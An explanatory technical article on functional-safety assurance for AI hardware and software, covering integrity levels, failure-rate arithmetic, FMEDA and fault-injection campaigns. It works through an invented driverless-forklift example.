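# Statistical Testing and Structured Testing Campaigns for AI Software and Hardware in Safety-Critical Systems

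## Random and systematic failures in safety engineering

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or damage the environment, such as a railway signal, an infusion pump or the brakes of a car. Its makers have to show that dangerous failures will be rare enough. They do this partly by estimating how often the hardware will break, and partly by using reviews, hazard analyses and coding rules to keep design mistakes out of the hardware and software. Neither approach suits machine learning well. A trained neural network does not wear out, so nobody can look up its breakdown rate, and no programmer wrote down its behaviour in advance, so reviewers have no complete specification to check it against. Developers therefore rely on testing for much of the evidence. They can sample from expected use to estimate a failure probability, which is statistical testing, or plan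 a structured testing campaign around the hazards and conditions of concern. An older distinction, between failures that occur at random and failures present in a design from the start, helps explain what each method can achieve.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A light curtain that cuts a machine's power when a hand crosses it provides functional safety, whereas rounding off a sharp edge makes the machine safer without relying on such a system. The main international standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. It defines a safety function as one that brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*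 (2024) carries these definitions over to AI. It is the Indian edition, with identical text, of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

Take a driverless forklift in a warehouse, an invented example with illustrative figures. A camera looks ahead, a neural network examines the images, and when the network detects a person the forklift must stop. The stop is a safety function. Its hazardous event is the forklift running into someone, and its safe state is standstill. The function has three parts:

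- the electronics, meaning the camera, the processor chips and the circuit that applies the brake;
- the ordinary software, which programmers wrote line by line and which turns a detection into a brake command;
- the trained network, which decides whether there is a person in the image.

How dependable does such a function have to be? IEC 61508 answers with four safety integrity levels, or SILs, which set how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously and how strictly its makers must develop it. SIL 4 is the most demanding. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the limits from the standard's 2010 edition:

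| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (high-demand or continuous use) | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (low-demand use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |

The hourly range for SIL 4 has a lower limit of one failure in a billion hours to stop anyone from claiming a lower failure rate. The limit does not require a function to fail that often. The standard has no SIL 0, and a function that cannot meet SIL 1 does not qualify as a safety function.

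The column to use depends on how often the function has to act. A poster from the manufacturer PR electronics puts the dividing line at one demand a year. A person enters the forklift's path once every 10 operating hours, and only the stop prevents harm, because nobody jumps clear and no driver is there to intervene. This is far more than one demand a year, so the hourly column applies. The target for the function's three parts together is at most 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2.

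Testers mostly count encounters, not hours, so the hourly limit needs to be converted to a limit per encounter. The forklift has an average of 0.1 encounters per operating hour. If *p* is the probability that it fails to stop in an encounter, dangerous failures occur at a rate of 0.1 × *p* per hour. To keep that rate at or below 0.000001, *p* must be at most 0.00001, or one failure to stop in 100,000 encounters.

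The forklift doesn't have to meet SIL 4, the highest level, even though 0.00001 is on the edge of SIL 4 in the per-demand column. The two columns give the same level for a function that a machine needs about once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure probability of 0.01 at one demand a year comes to roughly 0.000001 an hour, and both figures are the upper limit for SIL 2. If the forklift runs round the clock, it needs its stop nearly nine hundred times as often, so to reach the same level, each stop has to be about a thousand times less likely to fail.

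The per-demand column poses another problem for software. IEC 61508 defines its per-demand figure as average unavailability, roughly the share of time in which the equipment could not perform its function if a demand came. This definition suits a valve that has seized without anyone noticing until the next inspection. A program with a mistake still runs, so it counts as available even when it gives the wrong answer. The modelling chapter concludes that the probability of a wrong response per demand, which a software test measures, is strictly speaking a different quantity from the one in the standard's table. The hourly figure does not have this problem, at least where failures arrive independently and at a constant average rate. The forklift's target starts from the hourly figure, so its one in 100,000 can mean the probability of missing an encounter.

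### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time through physical degradation or disturbance, but engineers can estimate its rate. Petro Solutions' *Random and Systematic Failures* gives the example of a capacitor in a power supply. The liquid inside slowly evaporates until the capacitor stops conducting and the power supply fails. Engineers can't predict when this will happen to a particular unit, but they can estimate the failure rate from a large batch. If an operator runs 10,000 identical power supplies for 1,000 hours each and five fail, the rate is five failures in ten million unit-hours, or 0.0000005 per hour. The operator can expect a similar rate from the next batch if it is the same make and works under similar heat and load. Because the rate depends on the component and its conditions of use, engineers can use it in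 calculations.

A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, manufacture or use of a system. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and only correcting the cause removes it. Replacing a part with an identical one does not help, because the new part has the same flaw. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic because code does not age. If a program fails on a certain input in a certain state, it will fail every time that input and state recur.

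*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a case that shows how hard such a fault can be to detect. Assessors were examining what a piece of moderately critical software depended on in its surroundings. The developer assured them that it had nothing to do with satellite navigation, since it had no function that needed a location, it called no outside code known to rely on GPS, and the developer had explicitly tried to avoid any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Presumably the design had contained some dependence on GPS all along, which could have gone unnoticed for years as long as the signal was available.

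The same thing could happen in the forklift. Suppose its ordinary software loses the brake command whenever a low-battery warning arrives in the same millisecond. This almost never causes a failure in a warehouse with fresh batteries, but the same software on the same model of forklift fails far more often where worn batteries trigger constant warnings. The hourly failure rate measured at either site depends on how often the trigger occurs there as much as on the program, so it applies to the other site only if the trigger is equally common there. Adding a second copy of the program as a backup would not help, because both copies would lose the same command in the same millisecond, whereas two independent capacitors seldom fail in the same hour.

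Statistics can still apply to software, even though its failures are systematic. A program's response to a given input is fixed, but the inputs may arrive at random, as when people walk in front of a forklift at unpredictable times. If the inputs that trigger failures arrive at random, so do the failures, and testers can estimate how often they occur. Engineers sometimes argue that probability has no place in judging software because systematic failures are not random, but the modelling chapter rightly rejects this argument. Whether a trained network's errors can count as random in this sense is harder to say, and depends on how testers choose their cases.

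Some failures are hard to classify as random or systematic. IEC 61508-4 defines random hardware failure only in terms of degradation. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, objected that this leaves out a stray particle of radiation that flips a bit in memory. Such an event is random in the ordinary sense, but it involves no degradation. The definition above includes the words "or disturbance" to cover these events, because flipped bits are a major concern for the chips that run neural networks. Sensor noise is also hard to classify. It looks random from one reading to the next, but Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* points out that a designer could have chosen a less noisy sensor. A problem that a different design choice would have removed comes close to the definition of a systematic failure.

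### Why hardware gets a calculation and software mostly does not

Hardware can fail randomly or systematically. The forklift's brake circuit may fail because a transistor burns out, or because the designer chose a transistor too weak for the load. For random failures, engineers add up the components' failure rates and compare the total with the SIL's limit. There are no tabulated rates for design mistakes, so engineers guard against them with qualitative techniques, such as reviews, hazard analysis and coding rules. These techniques yield no failure probability, and someone must judge whether they are adequate.

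Conventional software has no parts that wear out, so only the second treatment applies to it. IEC 61508 assigns a SIL, with a numerical limit, to a safety function, and the software that helps carry out the function inherits that SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood noticed that the standard nevertheless does not require developers to show that the software meets the limit. Instead, it recommends development methods, with varying degrees of insistence. They thought that demonstrating the software's reliability should be routine, but knew of very few cases in which anyone had done it to an assessor's satisfaction. For the forklift, the limit of 0.000001 per hour applies to the whole function, but engineers routinely calculate a failure rate only for the electronics. The rest of the claim depends on the belief that careful methods produce software good enough to keep the whole function within the limit.

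According to clause 5 of TR 5469, hardware alone carried out safety functions before programmable systems were introduced, and engineers concentrated on making random hardware failures less likely and less harmful. As software took over more safety functions, they focused increasingly on the systematic failures that people introduce during design and development. Machine learning continues this shift. The clause notes that developers of learned functions work less from a specification and more from data, so existing measures against systematic failure need additions. It adds that developers also need further assurance that their measures are sufficient for the environment in which the system will work. When the document was published in 2024, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it.

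The way developers train a neural network shows what "less from a specification" means. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For the forklift, the developers collect images, and people label each one as containing a person or not. A training algorithm runs the images through the network, uses a formula called the loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times, and then the developers freeze the parameters and install the network. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) says that data determine the behaviour of such a component, whereas instructions determine that of a classical program. No one writes down what a person looks like. The choice of images and the loss function take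 the place of that statement, so a reviewer cannot trace a given piece of behaviour back to a given requirement. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as the component's specification and adds that it will always be incomplete, since no one can collect an image for every situation. Safety then depends on the network behaving sensibly in situations between the examples, which some learning algorithms do not readily ensure.

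### Two ways of testing

Because the network has no full specification, its developers rely heavily on testing. Any test needs a test oracle, which is the information used to decide whether the test has passed. For the forklift, the oracle can be a human label on an image or the tester's knowledge that a colleague is standing in the aisle. Statistical and structured testing differ in how testers choose their cases.

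Statistical testing uses cases drawn in proportion to expected use, so that the results support a numerical claim about failure probability. The testers need an operational profile, which gives the probability of each situation in use. If most people who step in front of the forklift are walking upright in good light, then so are most of the people in the test, and someone crouching behind a pallet appears as rarely as in the warehouse. The share of people the forklift fails to detect in the test then estimates the share it will fail to detect at work. If the target is one missed person in 100,000, the sample has to be very large.

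A structured testing campaign is a planned set of tests chosen from hazards, requirements and divisions of the operating conditions, with coverage and stopping rules stated in advance. If the hazard analysis names a person crouching behind a pallet, the testers stage that scene in bright light, in dim light and against the glare of an open loading door, even if it rarely happens. They learn a lot about how the system handles crouching people. But if crouching people make up a third of the tests and a tiny part of real encounters, the overall share of failed tests does not estimate the failure rate in the warehouse.

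The word "campaign" has no standard definition in this sense. TR 5469 does not include it among the seventeen terms it lists as its own, but it does use "structured tests" to mean tests set up for known scenarios, for example on a test track, and derived from safety analysis among other things. The wider meaning, with coverage and stopping rules fixed in advance, is a working definition. The options TR 5469 lists for simulation include both sampling cases according to a user profile and picking them for their criticality or the stress they put on the system.

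The GPS jammer case shows how much the choice can matter. Testers who sampled from ordinary use, in places where nobody jams the signal, could have tested for a very long time without seeing a failure. The assessors found the fault almost at once because they had a particular weakness in mind and tested for it. But their test did not measure how often the software would encounter a jammed signal in service, and nobody could say how many failures per hour the fault would cause without knowing that frequency.

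## Calculating the probability of hardware failure

The forklift's electronics, ordinary software and trained network share an allowance of 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour. Engineers can estimate in advance how much of this allowance random failures of the electronics will use up. They usually measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours, so the whole allowance is 1,000 FIT. The processor that runs the forklift's neural network has a failure rate of 200 FIT, but most of these failures either stop the forklift or set off a check that stops it, so the processor's dangerous failures use up much less than a fifth of the allowance.

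### From failure records to a constant rate

Engineers can take a failure rate from the manufacturer, from a handbook that covers similar parts, or from their own records of equipment in use. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, also accepts expert judgement, according to *Methods to Optimize Functional Safety Assessment for Automotive Integrated Circuits* (Bağbaba, 2022).

*Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) estimates a failure rate from the records of 35 valves, in which one dangerous failure is found in three years. The valves have run for a total of 919,800 hours, so the rate is about 1,100 FIT. With only one failure, this estimate is uncertain, and the upper end of a 70% confidence interval (a range whose method captures the true rate in 70% of cases) is about 3,700 FIT. IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industry, specifies an upper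 limit with at least 70% confidence instead of the plain estimate. Lundteigen considers this too cautious for such a small sample and also shows how to combine the new record with earlier knowledge. An earlier estimate of 2,000 FIT, with 3,000 FIT as a cautious alternative, is equivalent to four failures in two million hours. Adding the valves' one failure gives five in about 2.9 million hours, or roughly 1,700 FIT.

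The calculation then assumes that the rate stays constant. If λ is the rate, the probability that a unit survives for *t* hours is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

For the forklift's processor, λ is 0.0000002 per hour. Over a year of continuous running, λt is about 0.00175, so the probability of failure is about 0.175%. When λt is this small, the probability of failure is almost exactly λt, so engineers can add the rates of different parts and multiply by the hours.

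If the failure rate is constant, a chip that has run for five years is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Lundteigen notes that the same assumption about people would make the risk of dying independent of age. A constant rate also gives the processor a mean time to failure of 1/λ, which is five million hours, or about 570 years. This figure describes a large fleet during the years when the rate is constant, not how long a single chip is expected to last. If 570 forklifts run round the clock, about one processor will fail each year.

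Many components fail often at first because of manufacturing defects, then at a steady rate for a long period, and then more and more often as they wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, and the formula applies only to its flat part. *Product Certification*, by the safety-equipment certifier exida, gives the example of a solenoid valve whose failure rate starts to climb quickly after a useful life of 12 years. Lundteigen considers the assumption of a constant failure rate reasonable for electronics but weaker for mechanical parts. An operator can still use the formula for mechanical parts over short periods if someone recalculates the rate from fresh records and replaces the part before wear dominates, which the forklift's brake will need much sooner than its processor.

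### Sorting failures by their effect

The 200 FIT cover every way in which the processor can fail. If a failure makes it report a person who isn't there, the forklift stops for nothing, which is a nuisance but a safe failure. If a failure leaves it reporting a clear aisle, the forklift drives on, and the failure is dangerous. Engineers separate the two with a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, or FMEDA, which has five steps:

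1. Break the device into parts and list the ways in which each part can fail.
2. Divide each part's failure rate among those failure modes.
3. Decide whether each mode is safe or dangerous for the safety function in question.
4. Decide whether a built-in check would detect it.
5. Add up the rates in each category.

The third step depends on what the device is for. A valve that fails to close is dangerous if the safety action is to close it, but safe if the safety action is to open it. Even when the device's purpose is known, it may be hard to predict how a small electrical fault will affect a moving machine. Sini's *Novel Validation Techniques for Autonomous Vehicles* simulates the faulty circuit and the vehicle together to help classify such cases.

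Often nobody outside the chip's manufacturer knows enough to do the second and third steps properly. Analog Devices discusses an example in which an analyst apparently had a total of 744 FIT for a chip with four failure modes, and assigned a quarter of it to each mode. Another common approximation is to count half of the failures as safe and half as dangerous. One justification for such rough splits is that an FMEDA is useful more because it makes engineers think about failures than because of the number it produces, which may be true, but the number is still used in the safety claim.

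The forklift's processor has the half-and-half split, so 100 FIT are safe and 100 are dangerous. Its built-in checks might include a watchdog timer, which notices when the processor stops responding, and error-correcting codes in the memory. They detect 90% of the dangerous failures by rate. This share is the diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = dangerous detected rate ÷ total dangerous rate

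The remaining 10 FIT are dangerous and undetected. A second ratio, the safe failure fraction, also gives credit for failures that are safe to begin with:

safe failure fraction = (safe rate + dangerous detected rate) ÷ total rate

For the processor, this is (100 + 90) ÷ 200, or 95%. The table compares the processor with a real device, the 9203 driver from PR electronics, which operates solenoid valves and alarms. Schulze and Aschenbrenner (2024) carried out the driver's FMEDA for exida, and the two percentages in its column follow from the failure rates they reported.

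| | Forklift processor (invented) | 9203 driver |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 FIT | 214 FIT |
| Dangerous, detected | 90 FIT | 106 FIT |
| Dangerous, undetected | 10 FIT | 56 FIT |
| Total | 200 FIT | 376 FIT |
| Diagnostic coverage | 90% | 65% |
| Safe failure fraction | 95% | 85% |

The driver's checks miss about a third of its dangerous failures, yet its safe failure fraction is 85% because more than half of its failures are safe. A designer could exploit this by adding safe failures. Another 200 FIT of failures that caused needless stops would raise the safe failure fraction of the forklift's processor to 97.5% without reducing its undetected dangerous failures. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 closed part of this loophole. Lundteigen explains that failures with no effect on the safety function, and failures of parts that play no role in it, no longer count as safe.

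Diagnostic coverage is the least certain of the processor's figures because it varies across a chip. Bağbaba's example is an error-correcting code that protects a memory's cells well but not the decoder that selects which cell to read. Engineers therefore estimate coverage block by block and weight each block by its failure rate. In *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, Likhopoy, Park and colleagues did this for a neural-network accelerator that Samsung designed for cars. They assumed that failure rates were proportional to the number of transistors. Two large processing blocks, each with 31% of the failure rate, had to reach 96% coverage, whereas 60% was enough for the control block, which had only 2% of the rate. The weighted average, 91.4%, was a target that they then had to check by deliberately introducing faults (fault injection). They also defined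 coverage as a share of all failures, not only dangerous ones, so their percentage is not directly comparable with the forklift's 90%.

### Failures per hour and failures on demand

The processor contributes its undetected dangerous failure rate, 10 FIT, to the forklift's hourly figure. This is 1% of the 1,000 FIT allowance. It is equivalent to the forklift failing to stop for one person in every ten million it encounters, against a limit of one in 100,000 for the whole function. The other 99% of the allowance has to cover the rest of the electronics, the ordinary software and the network.

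Engineers can leave out the 90 FIT of detected failures only if detection forces the forklift into its safe state. Lundteigen gives this condition for functions that have to act often, because there may be no time for a repair before the next demand. If the forklift only logged the fault and kept driving until the evening, it could encounter someone before the repair, so the full 100 FIT would count and the processor would use 10% of the allowance.

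For a function that acts once a year or less, engineers calculate the average probability of failure on demand instead. Suppose the same processor controls an emergency valve in a chemical plant, and technicians test it every τ hours. Straight after a test, it has no hidden failure. The probability of one then grows almost in a straight line, reaching about λ_DU × τ just before the next test, where λ_DU is the undetected dangerous rate. The average over the interval is half of that:

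PFD ≈ λ_DU × τ ÷ 2

With 10 FIT and a test every 8,760 hours, the formula gives a probability of 0.0000438, or about one failure in 23,000 demands. Testing twice as often halves the probability. The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure, but Lundteigen gives 85% to 95% as an example of what a test may find in practice. More frequent testing would make the forklift little safer, because the next person in the aisle will normally expose a hidden failure long before the next inspection.

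### Backup channels that fail together

Adding a second channel should make failure much rarer, since both channels have to fail before the function is lost. If the two are identical and independent, the average probability of failure on demand falls from λ_DU × τ ÷ 2 to (λ_DU × τ)² ÷ 3. But a power surge or a hot enclosure can disable both, and so can a technician who miscalibrates one sensor and then repeats the mistake on the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual way to allow for it is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failure rate that comes from causes affecting all the channels. For two channels the formula becomes

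PFD ≈ ((1 − β) × λ_DU × τ)² ÷ 3 + β × λ_DU × τ ÷ 2

Lundteigen calculates the effect for devices with an undetected dangerous rate of 1,000 FIT, a yearly test and a β of 5%:

| Devices, any one of which is enough | PFD if failures are independent | PFD with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00438 | 0.00438 |
| 2 | 0.0000256 | 0.000242 |
| 3 | 0.000000168 | 0.000219 |
| 4 | 0.00000000118 | 0.000219 |

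The second device divides the calculated probability of failure by 171 if failures are independent, but by only 18 if the model includes common causes. The third device reduces it only a little further, and the fourth hardly at all. This is partly because the simple model assumes that a common cause always disables every device, which is too pessimistic for three or more. The PDS method, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, halves the common-cause term for three devices when one working device is enough.

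The value of β may determine the largest term in the calculation for a duplicated system, but it usually depends on judgement, because common-cause failures are too rare to yield much data. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist for estimating β from IEC 62061, the standard for machinery, which awards points for precautions. For example, separate signal cables earn 5 points, sensors that work on different physical principles earn 10, and having designers who understand common-cause failure earns 4. A total of 35 or less gives a β of 10%, and a total above 85 gives 1%.

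If the forklift had two such processors, either of which could stop it, and β were 5%, common-cause failures would contribute 0.5 FIT. Separate failures of both processors in the same year would contribute less than 0.001 FIT. Neither figure includes cases where the network fails to recognise a person, and a second copy of the network would fail in the same cases.

### Why a good failure rate is not enough

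IEC 61508 sets requirements for the safe failure fraction and hardware fault tolerance even when the hourly or per-demand failure rate is within the limit. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults a device can have and still perform its safety function. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* says these requirements are meant to prevent too much reliance on hardware reliability. The forklift's single processor has a fault tolerance of zero. Adding a second could raise it to one, but only if the two were sufficiently separate. The 9203 driver has two channels, but Schulze and Aschenbrenner do not allow a designer to combine them to reach a higher SIL, because the channels share components.

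The safe failure fraction is useful here because it is a ratio. If the processor's true failure rate were ten times the estimate in every category, its undetected dangerous rate would be 100 FIT instead of 10, but its safe failure fraction would still be 95%. A requirement on the fraction therefore still provides some protection when the rate data are badly wrong. It provides less protection if the split between safe and dangerous failures is wrong. If 80% of the processor's failures were dangerous instead of half, the fraction would fall to 92%, but an analyst who had assumed an even split would still calculate 95%.

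### The equivalent figures for cars

ISO 26262 uses similar arithmetic with different names. It has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers applying the standard assess whether hardware faults could violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake without cause". Bağbaba describes the standard's hardware metrics.

The single-point fault metric is the share of the failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal directly. Its formula subtracts from 100% the faults in parts with no protection and the faults that slip past the protection in other parts:

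single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) ÷ total rate

The latent fault metric deals with faults that do no harm until a second one occurs. Suppose a car has a spare processor and a circuit that compares its results with those of the main one. If the comparison circuit fails silently, the car still drives normally, but nothing will catch a later fault in the main processor. The metric counts such faults when neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices them:

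latent fault metric = 1 − latent rate ÷ (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures corresponds to IEC 61508's hourly figure. It limits the rate at which random failures violate the safety goal.

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Probabilistic metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 100 FIT |
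| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 FIT |

ISO 26262 doesn't cover warehouse forklifts, but its metrics can be applied to the forklift's processor for comparison. If the processor's 10 undetected FIT count as residual faults, its single-point fault metric is 95%, the same as its safe failure fraction. That is enough for ASIL B but not for ASIL C. To reach the 99% required for ASIL D, the processor's checks would have to detect 98% of dangerous failures instead of 90%. The processor comes closer to ASIL D on the probabilistic metric, where 10 FIT only just misses the limit. In a car, however, that limit would apply to the combined failure rate of all the hardware behind the same safety goal.

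The percentages can also hide differences within a chip. Ansys' *FMEDA and Diagnostic Coverage Metrics*, part of the manual for an analysis tool, describes an option to calculate the percentages separately for permanent faults and transient faults such as bit flips. In a combined figure, a memory with many well-covered bit flips could offset poor coverage of permanent faults elsewhere.

### How reliable the failure rates are

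Different sources can give very different failure rates for apparently the same equipment. Lundteigen compares the manufacturer's figures for the Rosemount 3051, a pressure transmitter, with the PDS data handbook, which draws on operating experience in the petroleum industry. The manufacturer gives 32 to 41 FIT for undetected dangerous failures, depending on the version. The handbook gives 2,000 FIT for pressure transmitters in general, roughly 50 to 60 times as high. The handbook figure is an average over many makes, so it doesn't prove that the manufacturer's figures are wrong. But manufacturers often leave out failures due to installation and use, and they hear little from customers once the guarantee has expired. Lundteigen recommends manufacturers' figures for comparing products and the handbook's for predicting failures in operation.

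If the forklift processor's undetected dangerous failure rate were 63 times the estimate, it would be 630 FIT and take up 63% of the allowance instead of 1%.

Much of the gap may come from systematic failures. The calculation is meant to cover only random failures, so the rate should exclude those caused by installing a sensor in the wrong place or calibrating it badly. But maintenance staff may lack the time to find the cause, so they repair the device and the same fault comes back. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to contribute most to failure rates in operation, and argues that the statistics should include them unless their cause has been completely removed. Including them makes the rate more realistic but also partly dependent on the site, like the rate of the forklift's low-battery fault. Field data therefore mix physical breakdowns with human mistakes, even though the standard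 treats the two separately.

New chips pose the opposite problem, because they have no long record of use. Bağbaba warns that newer manufacturing processes, which provide more computing power for the same area and energy, make chips more susceptible to radiation and ageing. Radiation raises the rate of flipped bits, and faster ageing would shorten the flat part of the bathtub curve. An engineer who applies a failure rate from older chips to the forklift's processor may underestimate both effects. A rate for physical failures also excludes design errors in the chip.

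## Injecting faults into hardware that runs neural networks

The figures for the forklift's processor assume that half of its 200 FIT are dangerous and that the built-in checks detect 90% of the dangerous half. Engineers can test such assumptions by fault injection, for example by flipping a bit in memory to see what the system does. These tests are particularly necessary for a chip that runs a neural network, because the network does millions of multiplications for every image and many of them hardly influence the answer. The chip's failure rate therefore doesn't show how often a fault would make the forklift overlook someone.

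### How a fault reaches the output

Most of a network's parameters are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. In a common 32-bit format, one bit of each weight gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the number's magnitude, and 23 give its digits. A particle of radiation can flip any of these bits without damaging the chip, causing what engineers call a soft error. Flipping the lowest digit bit of 0.2 changes it by less than one part in ten million, but flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 6.8 × 10³⁷. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the same jump through a language model running on a graphics processor (GPU), where the new value spread through later calculations and corrupted the output.

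The location of the fault also matters:

- A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every image until the system reloads the weight.
- A flipped bit in an activation, which is a value that one layer of the network passes to the next, affects only the current image.
- A fault in the control logic or in a memory address can make the chip read or write in the wrong place. This often crashes the program, but sometimes the chip puts a correct value in the wrong location and carries on.
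- A permanently faulty multiplier can give wrong products in every layer and every image that uses it.

Many systems run their neural networks on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip that does many of the network's multiplications in parallel. It keeps weights and activations in small local memories and reuses them, so one flipped bit can affect many calculations.

The effects of many faults also disappear inside the network. One common operation replaces negative values with zero, and another keeps only the largest value in each small area of an image. Both can discard values that a fault has corrupted. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* that these two operations stopped most injected faults from reaching the last layer of the image classifier AlexNet.

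### The steps of a campaign

A fault-injection campaign has six steps:

1. Choose a fault model, which is the kind of fault to imitate. A single flipped bit imitates radiation, and a bit stuck permanently at 0 or 1 imitates a damaged circuit.
2. Draw up a fault list. It contains every place where the fault could occur and, for temporary faults, every moment, or a random sample of these.
3. Choose a workload, meaning the inputs that the network processes while the fault is present.
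4. Choose the level at which to inject the fault: the circuit, the program's instructions or the network's own numbers.
5. Run the workload with and without each fault, and classify the difference.
6. Calculate a metric from the results.

Choosing the level at which to inject faults mainly means trading realism against speed. A circuit simulation can follow a fault through the chip's registers and components. For teams that have the chip's design, *Whose Fault Is It*, a paper on fault analysis for ISO 26262, recommends drawing random pairs of a signal and a clock cycle. But Chai and colleagues note that such simulations can be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and that the makers of the latest GPUs usually keep their internal designs secret. They instead injected faults at the instruction level, by flipping bits in the registers of a real chip while it ran a program. The fastest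 method is to change weights or activations in the network software. This works for any chip but can't reveal a crash caused by a corrupted address.

The workload has to be repeatable, or testers can't tell a fault's effect from ordinary variation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, turned off this randomness, so the same prompt always gave the same answer unless a fault changed it. An image network needs no such adjustment, but the forklift's test images must include people, because a fault that stops the network from detecting them would look harmless in images of an empty aisle.

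Chai and colleagues sort the outcomes into three classes. If the output is unchanged, the fault is masked. If the program crashes or stops with an error, it is a detected unrecoverable error. If the program finishes with a wrong output and no warning, it is silent data corruption. A crash is a safe failure for the forklift, provided the watchdog detects it and applies the brake. Silent corruption may be safe or dangerous.

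Researchers also define a wrong output differently. Li and colleagues mostly counted cases in which the classifier's top answer changed. Chai and colleagues counted a change to even one token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step, even if the answer still meant the same. Their percentages are therefore not comparable, and neither definition matches the failure that matters for the forklift, which is missing a person.

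For the last step, Li and colleagues calculated a failure rate for each part of an accelerator:

failure rate = raw fault rate × size of the part × probability of silent corruption

They applied it to Eyeriss, a research accelerator with a public design, scaled up to a newer manufacturing process. Its main buffer holds about 6.1 megabits. At their raw rate of 20.49 FIT (failures per billion hours) per megabit, the buffer would have about 125 bit flips in a billion hours. When the accelerator ran ConvNet, a five-layer classifier with ten categories, 69.7% of the faults injected into this buffer changed the top answer, which gives 87 FIT. With AlexNet, the share was 0.16%, which gives 0.2 FIT. A fault in the buffer was therefore more than 400 times as likely to change ConvNet's top answer as AlexNet's.

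Fault injection supplies only the last factor in the formula. Li and colleagues estimated the raw rate by taking other researchers' measurements of memory on an older process, correcting a mistake in them, and extrapolating to a newer process. A beam test avoids some of this guesswork. Engineers expose a working chip to a stream of particles far denser than natural radiation, count the wrong outputs, and scale the result down. The particles also strike control circuits that software injection cannot easily reach, although it is harder to tell which circuit caused a given error.

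### How many faults to inject

Testing every possible fault is rarely practical. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues did so for ResNet-20, an image classifier with only 268,346 weights. Each weight has 32 bits, and each bit can be stuck at 0 or 1, which makes 17,174,144 faults. Running 10,000 test images for each fault took about 37 days.

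Most campaigns test a random sample of faults instead. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, proposed a way to calculate the sample size, which Ruospo and colleagues give as

n = N ÷ (1 + e² × (N − 1) ÷ (t² × p × (1 − p)))

where *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the margin of error, *t* depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), and *p* is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. If nobody knows *p*, the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

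A network with 10 million 32-bit weights has 320 million bits that could flip. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, *e* is 0.01 and the formula gives 9,604 injections. The size of the network hardly affects this number, since a network ten times as large would need the same number of injections.

A margin of one percentage point is adequate if a third of the faults are dangerous, but useless if only one in a thousand is, because the true share could then be anywhere from zero to 1.1%. If the weights are in unprotected memory with the raw rate that Li and colleagues used, about 6,300 bits flip per billion hours. If 0.1% of these flips are dangerous, the dangerous rate is about 6 FIT, below ISO 26262's strictest limit of 10 FIT. At 1.1%, it is about 69 FIT.

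The 9,604 injections would give the engineers a somewhat more precise estimate than the planned margin implies, because that margin assumes the worst case, *p* = 0.5. They could expect about ten dangerous outcomes. If they saw exactly ten, the 95% interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.19%, or from 3 to 12 FIT, which still includes values on both sides of the limit. To estimate a share of one in a thousand to within a tenth of its value, they would need about 383,000 injections if they guessed *p* correctly beforehand, or 74 million if they left it at 0.5.

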